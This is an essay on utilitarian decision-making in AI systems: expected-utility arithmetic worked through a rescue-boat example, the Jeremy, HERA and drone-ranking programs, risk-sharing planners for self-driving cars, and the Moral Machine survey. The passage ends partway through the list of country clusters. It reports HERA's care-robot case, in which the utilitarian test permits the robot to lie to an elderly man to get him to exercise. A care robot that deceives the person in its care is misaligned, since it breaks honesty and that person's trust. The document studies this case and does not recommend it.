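# Utilitarian decision-making in AI systems and the measurement of community values

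## What a utilitarian decision procedure requires

Utilitarianism is the family of moral theories in which the rightness of an act depends on how much well-being it produces, counting everyone. To follow a utilitarian decision procedure, an agent predicts the results of each available action, gives each result a number for how good it is, and takes the action with the highest expected total. Computer scientists are interested in this procedure because a program can follow it. Data about an accident, a patient or a road can supply the predictions but not the numbers, so researchers have tried to get the numbers through preference elicitation, in which they show members of the public alternative results and record which they prefer.

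### The rule

Act utilitarianism is the most direct version of the theory. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, defines an act as right exactly when no other act open to the agent would have produced more overall well-being. He pictures an agent with seven possible acts, each leading to a different world, and ranks the worlds by the well-being they contain. If one world ranks highest, the agent must do the act that leads to it. If several tie for highest, any act that leads to one of them is right, and every other act is wrong.

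Overall well-being here is the sum of the well-being of every creature capable of having any. An act that helps one person a great deal can therefore be better than an act that helps many people slightly. The slogan "the greatest happiness of the greatest number" is misleading because the number of people helped matters only through the benefits they add to the sum.

A program has to choose before it knows the results, so it needs a version of the utilitarian rule that works under uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* gives the example of Alice, who buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home. The bus crashes and the teenager dies. Buying the ticket was wrong if judged by its actual consequences, but right if judged by what Alice could reasonably expect. Philosophers still argue over how to judge Alice, but she could only act on what she expected when she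 bought the ticket, and a program also has to act on expected consequences.

Some vocabulary makes the rule exact. An option is an action open to the system at the moment of choice, and an outcome is what happens if the system takes it. One option can have several possible outcomes, each with its own probability. Utility is the number that stands for how good an outcome is, and for a utilitarian it is a total, u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ, over the n people affected. Multiply the total utility of each possible outcome by its probability, add the products, and the result is the option's expected utility:

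EU(option) = Σ P(outcome | option) × (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)

The sum runs over all the outcomes the option might have. The rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility.

The Stanford entry separates classic utilitarianism into eleven claims, most of them logically independent of one another. The formula keeps the claims about maximising and about totals, but uses expected consequences instead of actual ones. It doesn't specify whether well-being consists of pleasure, satisfied preferences, or some longer list of goods, so the designer decides this when defining the u's.

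### One boat, two sites

Suppose, for example, that an automated dispatcher controls a single rescue boat after an accident on the water. It has time to send the boat to site A, where two elderly people are in danger, or to site B, where one child is in danger, but not to both. Going to A raises each elderly person's chance of survival by 0.6, and going to B raises the child's by 0.8. Let the value of an elderly person's life be 1 and the value of the child's be w. Here w is a value weight, the number given to one feature of an outcome relative to another.

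Suppose that nobody survives without the boat, and that the two people at A live or die independently. Then going to A saves both with probability 0.36, exactly one with probability 0.48 and neither with probability 0.16, so its expected utility is 0.36 × 2 + 0.48 × 1 = 1.2. Going to B scores 0.8w. If the two at A are clinging to the same piece of wreckage and will survive together or not at all, the sum is 0.6 × 2, which is 1.2 again. Any chance the three have without the boat adds the same amount to both options and drops out of the comparison. (The indifference to whether the two die together is a moral commitment, and it comes from the adding. Someone who thinks two deaths at once more than twice as bad as one would have to reject the simple sum.)

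The two options score the same when 0.8w = 1.2, so the break-even value of w is 1.5. The boat goes to A if w is lower than this and to B if it is higher.

Neither the facts of the accident nor utilitarianism determines w. Better survival estimates would change the 0.6 and the 0.8, and with them the break-even value, but not w. Equal consideration, one of the eleven claims, holds that a benefit to one person matters as much as a similar benefit to anyone else. This gives w = 1, and sends the boat to A, if survival is a similar benefit for a child and for someone of eighty-five, which is far from obvious. Health planners in a number of countries use the quality-adjusted life year, which David Poole and Alan Mackworth describe in their textbook Foundations of Computational Agents. A year of healthy life scores 1, death scores 0, and the utility of a treatment is the sum over the expected years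 of life. If the child can expect, say, 70 healthy years and each elderly person 10, then w is 7 and site B scores 5.6 to site A's 1.2. A designer could defend either way of counting as impartial, even though they send the boat to different sites.

### A standard for judging acts, or a procedure to run

In his 1789 treatise, one of the founding texts of utilitarianism, Jeremy Bentham described something close to an algorithm. For each person an act affects, the decision-maker values every pleasure and pain it produces by intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time, includes the further pleasures and pains that follow from those, and weighs the pleasures against the pains to get a balance. The decision-maker then adds up everyone's balances. Bentham did not expect this process to be "strictly pursued previously to every moral judgment", but he wrote that it may be "always kept in view",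 and that the closer actual deliberation comes to it, the more exact that deliberation will be.

Most later utilitarians have treated the principle as a criterion of rightness, a standard that an act meets or fails whatever the agent was thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to the laws of physics, which govern a golf ball's flight even though golfers need not calculate forces before they swing. Expected utility has a similar status in the theory of rational choice. The encyclopedia's entry *Decision Theory* presents it as a way to assess the results of decision procedures, so rational people need only act as if they maximised it.

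Eggleston collects several reasons for people not to calculate the consequences of each decision. The calculation is slow, and people resolve uncertain predictions in their own favour. Plans fail if everyone reconsiders them at every step, and promises and friendships suffer when people keep them only if the calculation favours doing so. Many act utilitarians therefore recommend whatever way of deciding would in fact produce the most well-being, which for most people is probably some variant of common-sense morality. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, doubts that this position is satisfactory, because it prescribes a procedure dominated by rules while giving rules no part in what makes an act right.

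A dispatcher program has no common-sense morality to fall back on, so its designers have to write or train a way of choosing into it. A criterion can't affect where the boat goes unless it is computed. Bench-Capon (2019), in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, agrees that the principle of utility is a criterion for judging actions, but he describes the artificial agent as receiving a utility function and picking actions that attempt to maximise it. On his account, the designer is responsible for choosing the function and for how the program calculates consequences.

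The objections that Eggleston collects apply to the dispatcher with different force. Slowness hardly matters when there are two options and a few multiplications. The dispatcher has no interests of its own to favour, though its owner may. The objection about plans and promises still applies in full. If the dispatcher has told the people at site A that the boat is coming, and a new estimate then puts site B slightly ahead, the bare rule redirects the boat to B, unless the designers have counted broken assurances as part of an outcome. A utilitarian designer could avoid this by giving the machine fixed rules, expecting them to do better overall, but would then have to do the calculation, or guess its result, when choosing the rules.

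In *Expected Utilitarianism*, Roff (2020) argues that a program trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward, follows the logic of a hedonistic act utilitarian, and that the criterion of right action and the procedure for choosing actions tend to become the same. She seems right that such a program maximises, but too quick to call it utilitarian. A chess program can maximise a reward that has nothing to do with anyone's happiness. The Stanford entry mentions an absurd theory that is still consequentialist in form, on which an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas, and an engineer could train a program on that reward too. A maximiser is utilitarian only if someone gives it a utility function that adds up everyone's well-being.

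### What the numbers have to mean

Suppose a respondent would rather save a child than one elderly person, and one elderly person than nobody. Any numbers in the same order record this ranking, such as 100, 1 and 0 or 1.2, 1 and 0. Numbers that record only an order are called ordinal utilities, and the formula cannot use them because its result depends on their size. If they are used as value weights, the boat goes to the child when the child's weight is 100, but to the elderly pair, whose weights total 2, when it is 1.2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives a general example with two even-odds gambles, one between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 and the other between outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order but raises the second average to 5, so the second gamble now ranks higher.

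Calculating expected utility requires cardinal utilities, in which the sizes of the differences are meaningful. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, found a way to infer these differences from a person's preferences among gambles. An interviewer offers the respondent a choice between saving one elderly person for certain and a gamble that saves the child with probability p and otherwise saves nobody. The interviewer then adjusts p until the respondent finds the two options equally good. If saving nobody scores 0, saving one elderly person scores 1 and saving the child scores w, then 1 = p × w, so w = 1/p. A respondent who is indifferent at p = 2/3 has a w of 1.5, exactly the break-even value. One who is indifferent at p = 1/2 has a w of 2 and would send the boat to the child.

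The zero and the unit of such a scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Multiplying all of a person's utilities by 4 and adding 1 does not change the person's preferences or the ratios between gaps in utility. One of these ratios is w, the gap between saving the child and saving nobody divided by the gap between saving one elderly person and saving nobody.

All this assumes that people rank gambles by expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern replaced the assumption with four axioms about preferences, which Abram Demski sets out on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research:

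- Completeness. Of any two gambles, the person prefers one or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity. A person who ranks M at least as high as L, and N at least as high as M, ranks N at least as high as L.
- Continuity. If M falls between L and N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence. If M is at least as good as L, then putting M in place of L inside a larger gamble cannot make that gamble worse.

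If a person's preferences satisfy these axioms, there is a utility function whose expected value ranks gambles just as that person does. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) formalised the proof of both existence and uniqueness in Lean 4, a program that checks each logical step.

The axioms themselves are more open to doubt. Transitivity is the easiest to defend, because a person with circular preferences will pay for a series of trades that leaves them back where they started with less money. Completeness looks weaker. The Stanford entry questions whether anyone should be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. Independence is awkward in the boat case, because it requires a respondent with w = 1.5, who finds A and B equally good, to find a coin toss between them equally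 good as well. Someone who prefers the toss because it gives all three people a chance violates the axiom, unless the fairness of the toss counts as part of the outcome.

Even if the axioms hold, the theorem shows only that one person's preferences between gambles are consistent with maximising some expected utility, not that this utility measures happiness. *Expected utility* (Quiggin, 2002) reports that Leonard Savage, who built his own version of the theory in 1954, warned against confusing this utility with the older notion of utility in riskless situations, and that the economist Kenneth Arrow described cardinal utility under certainty as "a meaningless concept". A respondent's 2/3 might reflect how much better it is to save the child, or partly a dislike of leaving a rescue to chance, and we cannot separate the two from the number alone.

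### Adding one person's numbers to another's

A utilitarian total adds utilities across people, but the axioms of expected utility theory don't justify doing so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people who both prefer a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Both are also indifferent between Bangkok and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Although their preferences match exactly, one may love the idea of Cardiff while the other merely dislikes it less than the alternatives, and their choices among these gambles would not reveal the difference.

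If one resident's utilities for sending the boat to A and to B are 3 and 2, and another's are 4 and 4.5, A has the higher total, by 7 to 6.5. Multiplying the second resident's utilities by 10, as the theorem allows, gives B the higher total, by 47 to 43, even though neither resident's preferences have changed.

Adding up utilities requires interpersonal comparisons, which are claims that one person's utility difference is larger or smaller than another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that without such comparisons, replacing each person's utilities Wᵢ with aᵢWᵢ + bᵢ loses no information, even if the positive multiplier aᵢ differs from person to person. The utilitarian ranking becomes meaningful once everyone has the same multiplier, which gives their utilities a common unit. The constants bᵢ can still differ, because adding a constant to one person's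 scale changes the total for every option by the same amount.

The rescue case involves two interpersonal comparisons that are easy to confuse. The first is the value weight w, which puts the child's survival at w times an elderly person's. A single respondent can make that judgement, and the gamble over p will record it. But respondents will disagree about w, and a designer who adds up their utilities is making a second comparison, between the respondents themselves, which none of them has been in a position to settle. Harsanyi's theorem derives a weighted sum of utilities from axioms much like those above, but it does not determine the weights.

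The comparison need not be exact to be useful. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, develops a middle position between full comparability and none, and finds that even very weak assumptions can narrow the acceptable choices to a relatively small set. In the boat example, if everyone agrees only that w lies between 2 and 4, the boat would go to the child, whereas a range from 1 to 2 would leave the decision open.

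### The steps of the task

Carrying out the rule takes six steps, and they call for different kinds of evidence.

1. List the options. Here they are site A and site B, though someone has to decide whether a coin toss belongs on the list.
2. Predict the outcomes. The 0.6 and the 0.8 are claims of fact, and rescue records could correct them. Which features of an outcome to describe (how many survive, their ages, any assurance already given) is partly a moral decision.
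3. Obtain the values. Leaving w unstated does not remove it, because any choice between A and B puts it on one side of 1.5 or the other. Foundations of Computational Agents warns that if society avoids such conversations, AI tools will contain someone else's utilities.
4. Combine people. This is aggregation, the step from many respondents' values of w to one value or one decision, and it needs the interpersonal comparison that the axioms do not provide.
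5. Choose the option with the highest expected utility. With the rest in place this is arithmetic, and programmed systems handle it easily.
6. Test the choice by varying the values, which Poole and Mackworth call sensitivity analysis. At w = 1.4 site B scores 1.12 and the boat goes to the elderly pair; at w = 1.6 it scores 1.28 and the boat goes to the child.

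## How machines have been programmed to choose the best outcome

Utilitarian programs differ more in where their utilities come from than in their arithmetic. The user may enter the utilities, or the designer may set them beforehand as numbers, rankings or weights on moral principles.

### Jeremy and the sum of pleasures

In 2005 Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen described Jeremy, a program that carries out a cut-down version of Bentham's calculation. For every available action, the user lists the people it affects and enters three numbers for each of them: how intense the person's pleasure or displeasure will be (on a scale from 2 to −2, for instance), how many days it will last, and how probable it is. Jeremy then computes

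total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability)

with one term for each person, and the action with the highest total is the right one.

Suppose the operator of the rescue boat uses Jeremy, counts in years instead of days, and rates everyone's remaining life at intensity 1. With 70 years ahead for the child and 10 for each elderly person, as before, site A scores 2 × (1 × 10 × 0.6) = 12 and site B scores 1 × 70 × 0.8 = 56. The durations set the value weight w at 7, although the operator never stated one, just as they did with quality-adjusted life years. Site A would win only if the operator rated the elderly pair's remaining years more than 4⅔ times as intense as the child's. Because the scale uses whole numbers and stops at 2, that is impossible unless the operator rates the child's life at zero or below.

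The total also depends on whom the operator lists. If the operator adds the child's two parents, who would each grieve at intensity −2 for 20 years, the total for site A falls to 12 − 80 = −68, because the child is certain to die if site A is chosen. The total for site B falls only to 56 − 16 = 40. If the operator forgets to add the elderly pair's families too, the comparison is heavily biased towards saving the child, even though the operator has made no judgement about age.

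In *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein argue that utilitarian planning software needs an explicit list of everyone whose welfare counts and a model of how its actions affect each of them. When a car merges into another lane, the list could include cyclists, road workers and businesses that depend on the road, though the paper's examples include only other motorists. They think engineers who have to write the list are less likely to forget somebody, but they acknowledge that the engineers then have much more to model.

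Jeremy's designers thought that a machine could follow act utilitarianism better than people do, because people make arithmetic mistakes, favour themselves and their friends, and overlook possible actions. Only the advantage in arithmetic seems secure. Prompting the user for more actions may reduce oversights, but the user also supplies the intensities, so any favouritism in them affects the total. The Andersons themselves came to prefer several duties that can override one another, since act utilitarianism can justify sacrificing one person for a greater net good and ignores what people deserve for their past behaviour.

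### HERA: several tests on one model

HERA (hybrid ethical reasoning agents) is a software library that applies several moral tests to the same situation. In *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel represent the situation with a causal agency model, which lists the possible actions, their consequences, the conditions under which each consequence happens, and what the robot intends by each action. The designer assigns a whole-number utility to every action and consequence. The utilitarian test permits an action if no alternative has a higher total utility.

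Lindner and colleagues give the example of a care robot whose job is to get an elderly man, Mr Smith, to exercise. He is unmotivated, so the robot considers telling him, falsely, that it will go to the junkyard if it fails. Believing this would motivate him to exercise, and he would become healthy. They value the false belief at −1, health at +5 and ill health at −5. Lying therefore scores 4 and not lying scores −5, so the utilitarian test permits only the lie.

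HERA also contains the principle of double effect, which allows an agent to cause harm as a side effect of doing good but not as a means to it. To find out whether a harm is a means, the program removes it from the model and checks whether the good result still follows. Without the false belief, Mr Smith has no motivation, doesn't exercise and doesn't become healthy, so the false belief is a means and the principle forbids the lie. Another test, based on Pareto dominance, rejects an option only if some alternative is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. It permits both lying and not lying, since lying makes Mr Smith healthy and not lying spares him a false belief.

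The utilitarian verdict depends on the designer's numbers and would change if the false belief scored below −10. Double effect forbids the lie at any negative score, because its verdict depends on the causal chain. It is not always the stricter test. In another case, it permits the crew of a sinking boat to save three passengers by throwing the biggest man overboard. He would drown whatever the crew did, so by the program's test the throw does not cause his death.

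When the tests disagree, Lindner and colleagues suggest that the robot can hesitate and ask people what they think is right. That seems sensible for a care robot, but a rescue dispatcher may have no time to ask. HERA's causal rules also make each consequence either true or false, so they can't represent the dispatcher's probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8. A designer would have to multiply the utilities by these probabilities beforehand.

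HERA can represent doubt about values, however. In the Cake or Death thought experiment, a robot must choose between baking three people a cake and killing them, without knowing whether people consider either one good or bad. It starts with four equally likely models, in which a cake is worth +1 or −1 and three deaths are worth +3 or −3, and it revises their probabilities as it observes praise and blame. Seeing someone praise a cake leaves its confidence that baking is permissible, by the utilitarian test, at 0.5, because whether the deaths count as +3 or −3 determines which option is better, whatever a cake is worth. Seeing someone condemn a killing then raises the confidence to 0.8. The robot learns only whether each value is positive or negative, because the designer has already decided that three deaths matter three times as much as a cake.

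### Ranking harms of different kinds

Whole-number utilities put a false belief and a man's health on the same scale. *Embedded ethics* (Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier, 2018) uses rankings instead. The designer describes a situation as a set of facts, such as whether five people are alive, labels each resulting fact as positive or negative, and ranks the facts against one another. Under the paper's utilitarian test, one decision is better than another if its positive facts outrank the other's positive facts and its negative facts are less bad. If no decision meets both conditions, the test returns "undetermined".

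They try the test on a military drone whose mission is to destroy a missile launcher that threatens an allied ammunition factory. Before the drone can do so, a missile heads for a supply shed near some civilians. The drone can put itself in the missile's path, which protects the civilians but destroys the drone and leaves the factory exposed. Or it can destroy the launcher while the missile harms the civilians. Without a way to rank people against drones and factories, the test returns "undetermined" for both decisions.

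To get an answer, Bonnemains and colleagues sort the facts into two "fields", humans and goods, and assume that any fact about humans outranks any fact about goods. The drone must then shield the civilians. This is a strong assumption because, as they acknowledge, the ranking ignores amounts. A bruise to one civilian would outrank the loss of the factory.

The designer also has to extend the ranking of single facts to a ranking of sets of facts. The same ranking of single facts can favor different actions depending on the rule used to extend it. Suppose someone can stop a trolley from killing five people by pushing a heavy man in front of it. The designer ranks the five lives above the man's life, but ranks not becoming a murderer above the five lives. Pushing saves the five, while holding back saves the man and avoids murder. One rule requires each good result of pushing to outrank at least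 one good result of holding back. Under this rule pushing comes out ahead, because five lives outrank one. A stricter rule requires each good result of pushing to outrank every good result of holding back. Under this rule pushing does not come out ahead, because saving the five does not outrank avoiding murder.

The framework also assumes that all human lives are equal and that the machine knows all the effects of each decision. In the boat case, the first assumption would replace w, and the boat would go to A because two survivors outrank one. The second assumption matters just as much because rankings cannot be averaged over probabilities. The boat would still go to A if each elderly person's chance of rescue fell from 0.6 to 0.1, even though the expected number saved would then be 0.2 at A and 0.8 at B. Bonnemains and colleagues think that formal definitions make subjectivity easier to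 locate, not that they remove it.

### Sharing out risk on the road

Designs for self-driving cars put probability back at the centre. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, define a person's risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. Their planner repeats four steps while the car is moving:

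1. Generate many possible trajectories, predict where the other road users will go, and calculate everyone's risk on each trajectory.
2. Sort the trajectories into four levels of validity. To reach the top level, a trajectory must keep risk below a set maximum.
3. Calculate a cost for each trajectory in the highest level that has any.
4. Follow the one with the lowest cost, then plan again.

The maximum in step 2 resembles a hard constraint, which is a rule that removes an option no matter how high its utility. The difference is that the car may exceed the maximum when no trajectory stays below it.

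The planner estimates harm on a scale from 0 to 1 from speeds, masses, the angle of the collision and the area of impact, using a statistical model fitted to American crash records. The model calculates each road user's change in speed by multiplying the relative speed of the two by the other party's share of their combined mass. If a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, the cyclist's change in speed is about 94 per cent of the relative speed. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately leave out age, gender and quality of life.

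In ordinary driving, the total cost includes comfort and progress towards the destination as well as risk. If no valid trajectory exists, the planner considers only the risk cost:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

- J_B is the average risk, (R₁ + … + Rₙ)/n, over the n road users. This is the utilitarian term.
- J_E is the average difference in risk between each pair of road users, so it penalises unequal distributions.
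- J_M is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power of at least 1.
- J_R reduces the weight on people who are responsible for the danger, for instance because they broke a traffic rule. The planner multiplies each person's risk Rᵢ by a degree of responsibility rᵢ, which is always below 1, and adds the results. (The paper gives J_R as a plain sum. It seems to need dividing by n, as the average risk is, or a large rᵢ could make the planner gain by endangering that person.)

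The weights can change which trajectory the planner chooses. Suppose one trajectory gives three people risks of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.08, another gives them 0.05 each, and the other two terms are the same for both. The average risk is 0.04 on the uneven trajectory and 0.05 on the even one, so a planner that minimized only the average would choose the uneven one. The average difference between pairs is 0.04 on the uneven trajectory and zero on the even one. With equal weights, these two terms add up to 0.08 for the uneven trajectory and 0.05 for the even one, so the planner chooses the even one. It switches to the uneven one when w_E falls below a quarter of w_B.

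These weights apply to principles rather than to lives. Because the harm estimate ignores age, w would not appear in the boat case. If death counts as a harm of 1, going to A leaves an average risk of 0.6 and an average difference of 0.4, while going to B leaves 0.73 and 0.53. The worst harm is the same either way, so A is the better choice for any positive weights.

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their ethical planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios with equal weights, which they offer only as an example. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimises the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignores risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the car's risk was about the same under the ethical and selfish planners, but the risks to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists, were significantly lower under the ethical one. The simulated accidents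 are weaker evidence for the ethical planner, because total harm to other road users was similar under both. The researchers attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. They also left the responsibility term out of the comparison because the simulated road users did not react to the car.

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, use the average, equality and worst-harm terms to train a driving agent by reinforcement learning. The agent learns to maximise a reward for driving well while keeping its expected ethical cost below a threshold. They report that, in simulations built from recorded American traffic, it reduced ethical risk compared with their baselines and maintained driving performance. The designers' values shape both the ethical cost and the reward. The reward gives 25 points for reaching the destination and deducts 10 for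 hitting another vehicle. It deducts 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist and the same for leaving the road, so only the ethical cost can make hitting a pedestrian worse than driving off the road.

In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) object that Geisslinger's planner estimates everyone's risk from the car's point of view. A car may have a cyclist clearly in view while the cyclist has little idea what the car will do next. Their planner therefore calculates two costs. The egoistic cost is based on the car's estimate of the risk to itself, and the altruistic cost is based on the risk to each other road user, given that person's uncertainty about the car. The collective cost is the average of the two. This gives a unit of risk the same weight whoever bears it, so minimising the collective cost amounts to minimising a utilitarian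 total.

In 683 simulated scenarios, switching from the egoistic to the collective cost raised the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and cut the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The altruistic planner produced the highest total risk because it placed so much on the car. Minimising collective risk is expected to lower it, so the useful finding is how little the car's own risk rose. The exact percentages may not carry over to real roads, because Tolksdorf and colleagues set the other road users' uncertainty by hand and their simulated traffic did not react to the car.

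Geisslinger and colleagues think the weights should come from a social consensus and propose user studies as the next step. In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, Gros, Kester and colleagues asked 89 Dutch university students to choose between outcomes of traffic dilemmas. They used the choices to estimate weights for six attributes, including physical harm, legality and moral responsibility. The fitted model correctly predicted an average of 63.8 per cent of choices in cross-validation, which tests a model on answers left out of the fitting.

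### Evaluation, search and the designer's model

Even with the right weights, a machine can only compare the consequences its model contains. Bench-Capon argues that a consequentialist agent needs two parts, an evaluation function to score the consequences and a search procedure to generate them. A chess program has both parts, as does Alan Winfield's rescue robot, which simulates its possible actions before it moves. Given the success of chess programs, Bench-Capon thinks such an agent could well be better than a human at identifying consequences. But in chess the legal moves are fixed, the whole position is visible, and the opponent is trying to win, and these conditions rarely hold outside the game.

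Bench-Capon works through the problem with Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper. In summer, each can play or give up pleasure to work and store food. In winter, the ant has a surplus and the grasshopper, who played, has to ask for food. The ant can give some away, or keep it for a feast and let the grasshopper die. If the ant's search stops at this winter, giving looks better, because a life matters more than a feast. Bench-Capon argues that a longer search may favour refusing, at least after a second or third offence, since grasshoppers who can count on free food have no reason to work. The ant's choice therefore depends on both what it values and how far ahead it searches.

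Now suppose the grasshopper has a gun. The designer did not consider this when listing the possible moves, so an ant that has calculated that refusing is best will refuse, and the grasshopper will shoot it. A person would see the gun and reconsider. The ant can fail this way even if its values are right and its probabilities for the listed outcomes are accurate, because the list is incomplete. The philosopher John Horty proposed a more cautious rule, under which an action is wrong only if some alternative does at least as well in every possible state and better in some. His rule needs no probabilities, but it would not save the ant either, because it still needs a complete list of outcomes.

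The evaluation function can have gaps too. Bench-Capon imagines a chess program that can either force a draw or play on in a position it is likely to lose. Taking the draw is sensible if only its own result matters. If its team needs a win, it should play on in case its opponent makes a mistake, but its evaluation function won't account for this if the designer never thought of team matches.

Bench-Capon argues that programming rules instead would not avoid the problem, because rules also depend on the designer's model. Designers often program a prohibition by deleting the forbidden move, so that the agent cannot make it. An ant that cannot give food to idlers will refuse the armed grasshopper, just as the calculating ant did, and will die in the same way. A consequentialist would judge the refusal wrong, though perhaps excusable, while someone who judges acts by rules would call it right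 because the ant obeyed the rule. Few people would accept that defence of a machine, particularly if its designers knew that it would follow rules blindly.

The reply is convincing, but it does not make the designs equal. Bench-Capon recommends rules for small systems, such as electronic marketplaces, where the designer can foresee every situation, and search for larger problems that are still well defined. For open-ended problems he proposes an agent that weighs arguments about competing values and accepts arguments from others, so the grasshopper could tell the ant about the gun. The drawback, as he recognises, is that the grasshopper could also lie about having a gun.

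The rescue dispatcher's best choice also depends on what other vessels are doing. If a fishing boat is already certain to reach the child at site B in time, sending the rescue boat there adds nothing, and A is the better choice at any value of w. A dispatcher that has w set at 7 and doesn't model other vessels would still send the rescue boat to B, and the two elderly people at A would drown.

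## Asking people to choose between outcomes

Many designers of utilitarian programs would like the public to set the weights. They usually use pairwise comparisons, in which people see two outcomes and choose the better one. A single answer only puts a limit on a value weight. If a respondent would rather save one child than two elderly people, when both rescues are certain to succeed, her w is above 2, provided that she adds up lives at all. To learn whether a respondent's w is above the boat's break-even value of 1.5, a survey could offer a choice between saving two children and saving three elderly people, because 2w exceeds 3 exactly when w exceeds 1.5.

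Anyone who writes a survey asking people to choose between outcomes has to decide whom to ask, which features of the outcomes to show, whether the outcomes are certain or risky, which answers to allow, and how often to ask. Any of these decisions can change the weights estimated from the answers.

### The Moral Machine

In June 2016, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and their collaborators opened a website called the Moral Machine. It showed visitors a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. The car would kill one group of characters if it stayed on course and another if it swerved, and visitors clicked on the outcome they found preferable. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million of these decisions, which about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories had made in ten languages.

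The experiment tested nine factors. Six concern the characters: their species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The other three are whether the car has to swerve, whether the characters are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. Visitors saw thirteen dilemmas per session, two for each of the six character factors and one that was entirely random.

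For an age dilemma, the program drew one to five pairs of characters of the same gender but different ages, such as a boy and an elderly man, and put the younger member of each pair on one side and the older on the other. For a number dilemma, it put the same one to four characters on both sides and then added more to one. For every dilemma, it also randomly chose which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one of the groups was inside the car, and what the crossing signals showed. These settings gave 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 versions of each of 1,421,927 combinations of characters, or about 26 million dilemmas.

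Because the program varied the factors at random, Awad and colleagues could estimate the effect of each one separately. The effect of age is the probability that respondents spared a group when it was the younger one, minus the probability that they spared it when it was the older one, averaged over everything else. In these dilemmas a younger group always faced an older one and exactly one of them survived, so the two probabilities add up to 1. The estimated effect of 0.49 therefore means that respondents spared the younger group about 74.5 per cent of the time. The table converts all nine effects the same way.

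| Factor | Group or action that respondents favoured | Effect | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species | Humans over pets | 0.58 | 79% |
| Number | More characters over fewer | 0.51 | 75.5% |
| Age | Younger over older | 0.49 | 74.5% |
| Law | Legal over illegal crossing | 0.35 | 67.5% |
| Social status | Executives over homeless people | 0.35 | 67.5% |
| Fitness | Fitter over less fit | 0.16 | 58% |
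| Gender | Women over men | 0.12 | 56% |
| Position | Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | 55% |
| Intervention | Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 | 53% |

In the random dilemmas, respondents were most likely to spare a baby in a stroller, then a girl, a boy and a pregnant woman. They were less likely to spare a criminal than a dog.

The effects are not value weights. Age and number have almost the same effect, but this doesn't show that youth counts for about as much as an extra life. The age dilemmas always had equal numbers on the two sides, and the number dilemmas put the same characters on both sides before adding any extras. Only the one random dilemma in each session could set one child against two elderly people, as the boat dilemma does. Someone who would save a child over one elderly person but not over two would answer every age dilemma the same way as someone who would save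 a child over a hundred. Researchers can estimate a trade-off between age and number by fitting a statistical model to the answers, but only with further assumptions.

The size of an effect also depends on which dilemmas the program generates. Some later dilemmas set a group against another of the same kind, such as children against children, and Awad and colleagues left these out of the main results. They calculate that including such dilemmas in equal numbers would have halved the effects of age, gender, fitness, status and species. Nobody can favour the young when both groups are young, so half of the age dilemmas would have contributed a difference of zero. The age effect would have dropped from 0.49 to about 0.25 without any change in people's values.

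### Whom to ask

Visitors to the Moral Machine chose to take part rather than being sampled from the public. Of the 492,921 who filled in an optional demographic survey, about 70 per cent were men, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. The standard error of the age effect is 0.0008, but it measures only the chance variation between samples drawn in the same way, so the forty million decisions could still differ from those the wider public would make.

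Awad and colleagues tried to correct for this among American respondents. They grouped the respondents by age, gender, income and education, and gave more weight to groups that were underrepresented on the website. Only the preference for pedestrians over passengers changed noticeably. This suggests that imbalances in those four characteristics had little effect on the other results, but the method assumes that, within each group, people who visited the site resemble those who didn't. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, and warn policymakers not to treat the data as conclusive evidence of what societies prefer.

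They also suggest that the sample is close to the tech-savvy people who are likely to adopt driverless cars first. This gives manufacturers a good reason to care about the results, but the reason is weaker for everyone else because a car's choices also affect pedestrians who will never own one. The rescue service has the same problem on a smaller scale. It could survey people who live nearby, people who go out on the water, or people who pay for the boat. Residents over eighty have more to lose from a high w than anyone else in the survey.

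Respondents' age, education, gender, income, politics and religion made only a modest difference to their answers. Each changed the nine preferences by less than 0.1, and none reversed a preference. For example, women favoured female characters more strongly than men did, but men favoured them too.

Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, put each country's nine effects on a common scale, and used a program that groups the countries with the most similar results. They found three clusters:

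- The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries.
- The Eastern cluster contains Japan, Taiwan and other countries in the Far East, along with Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
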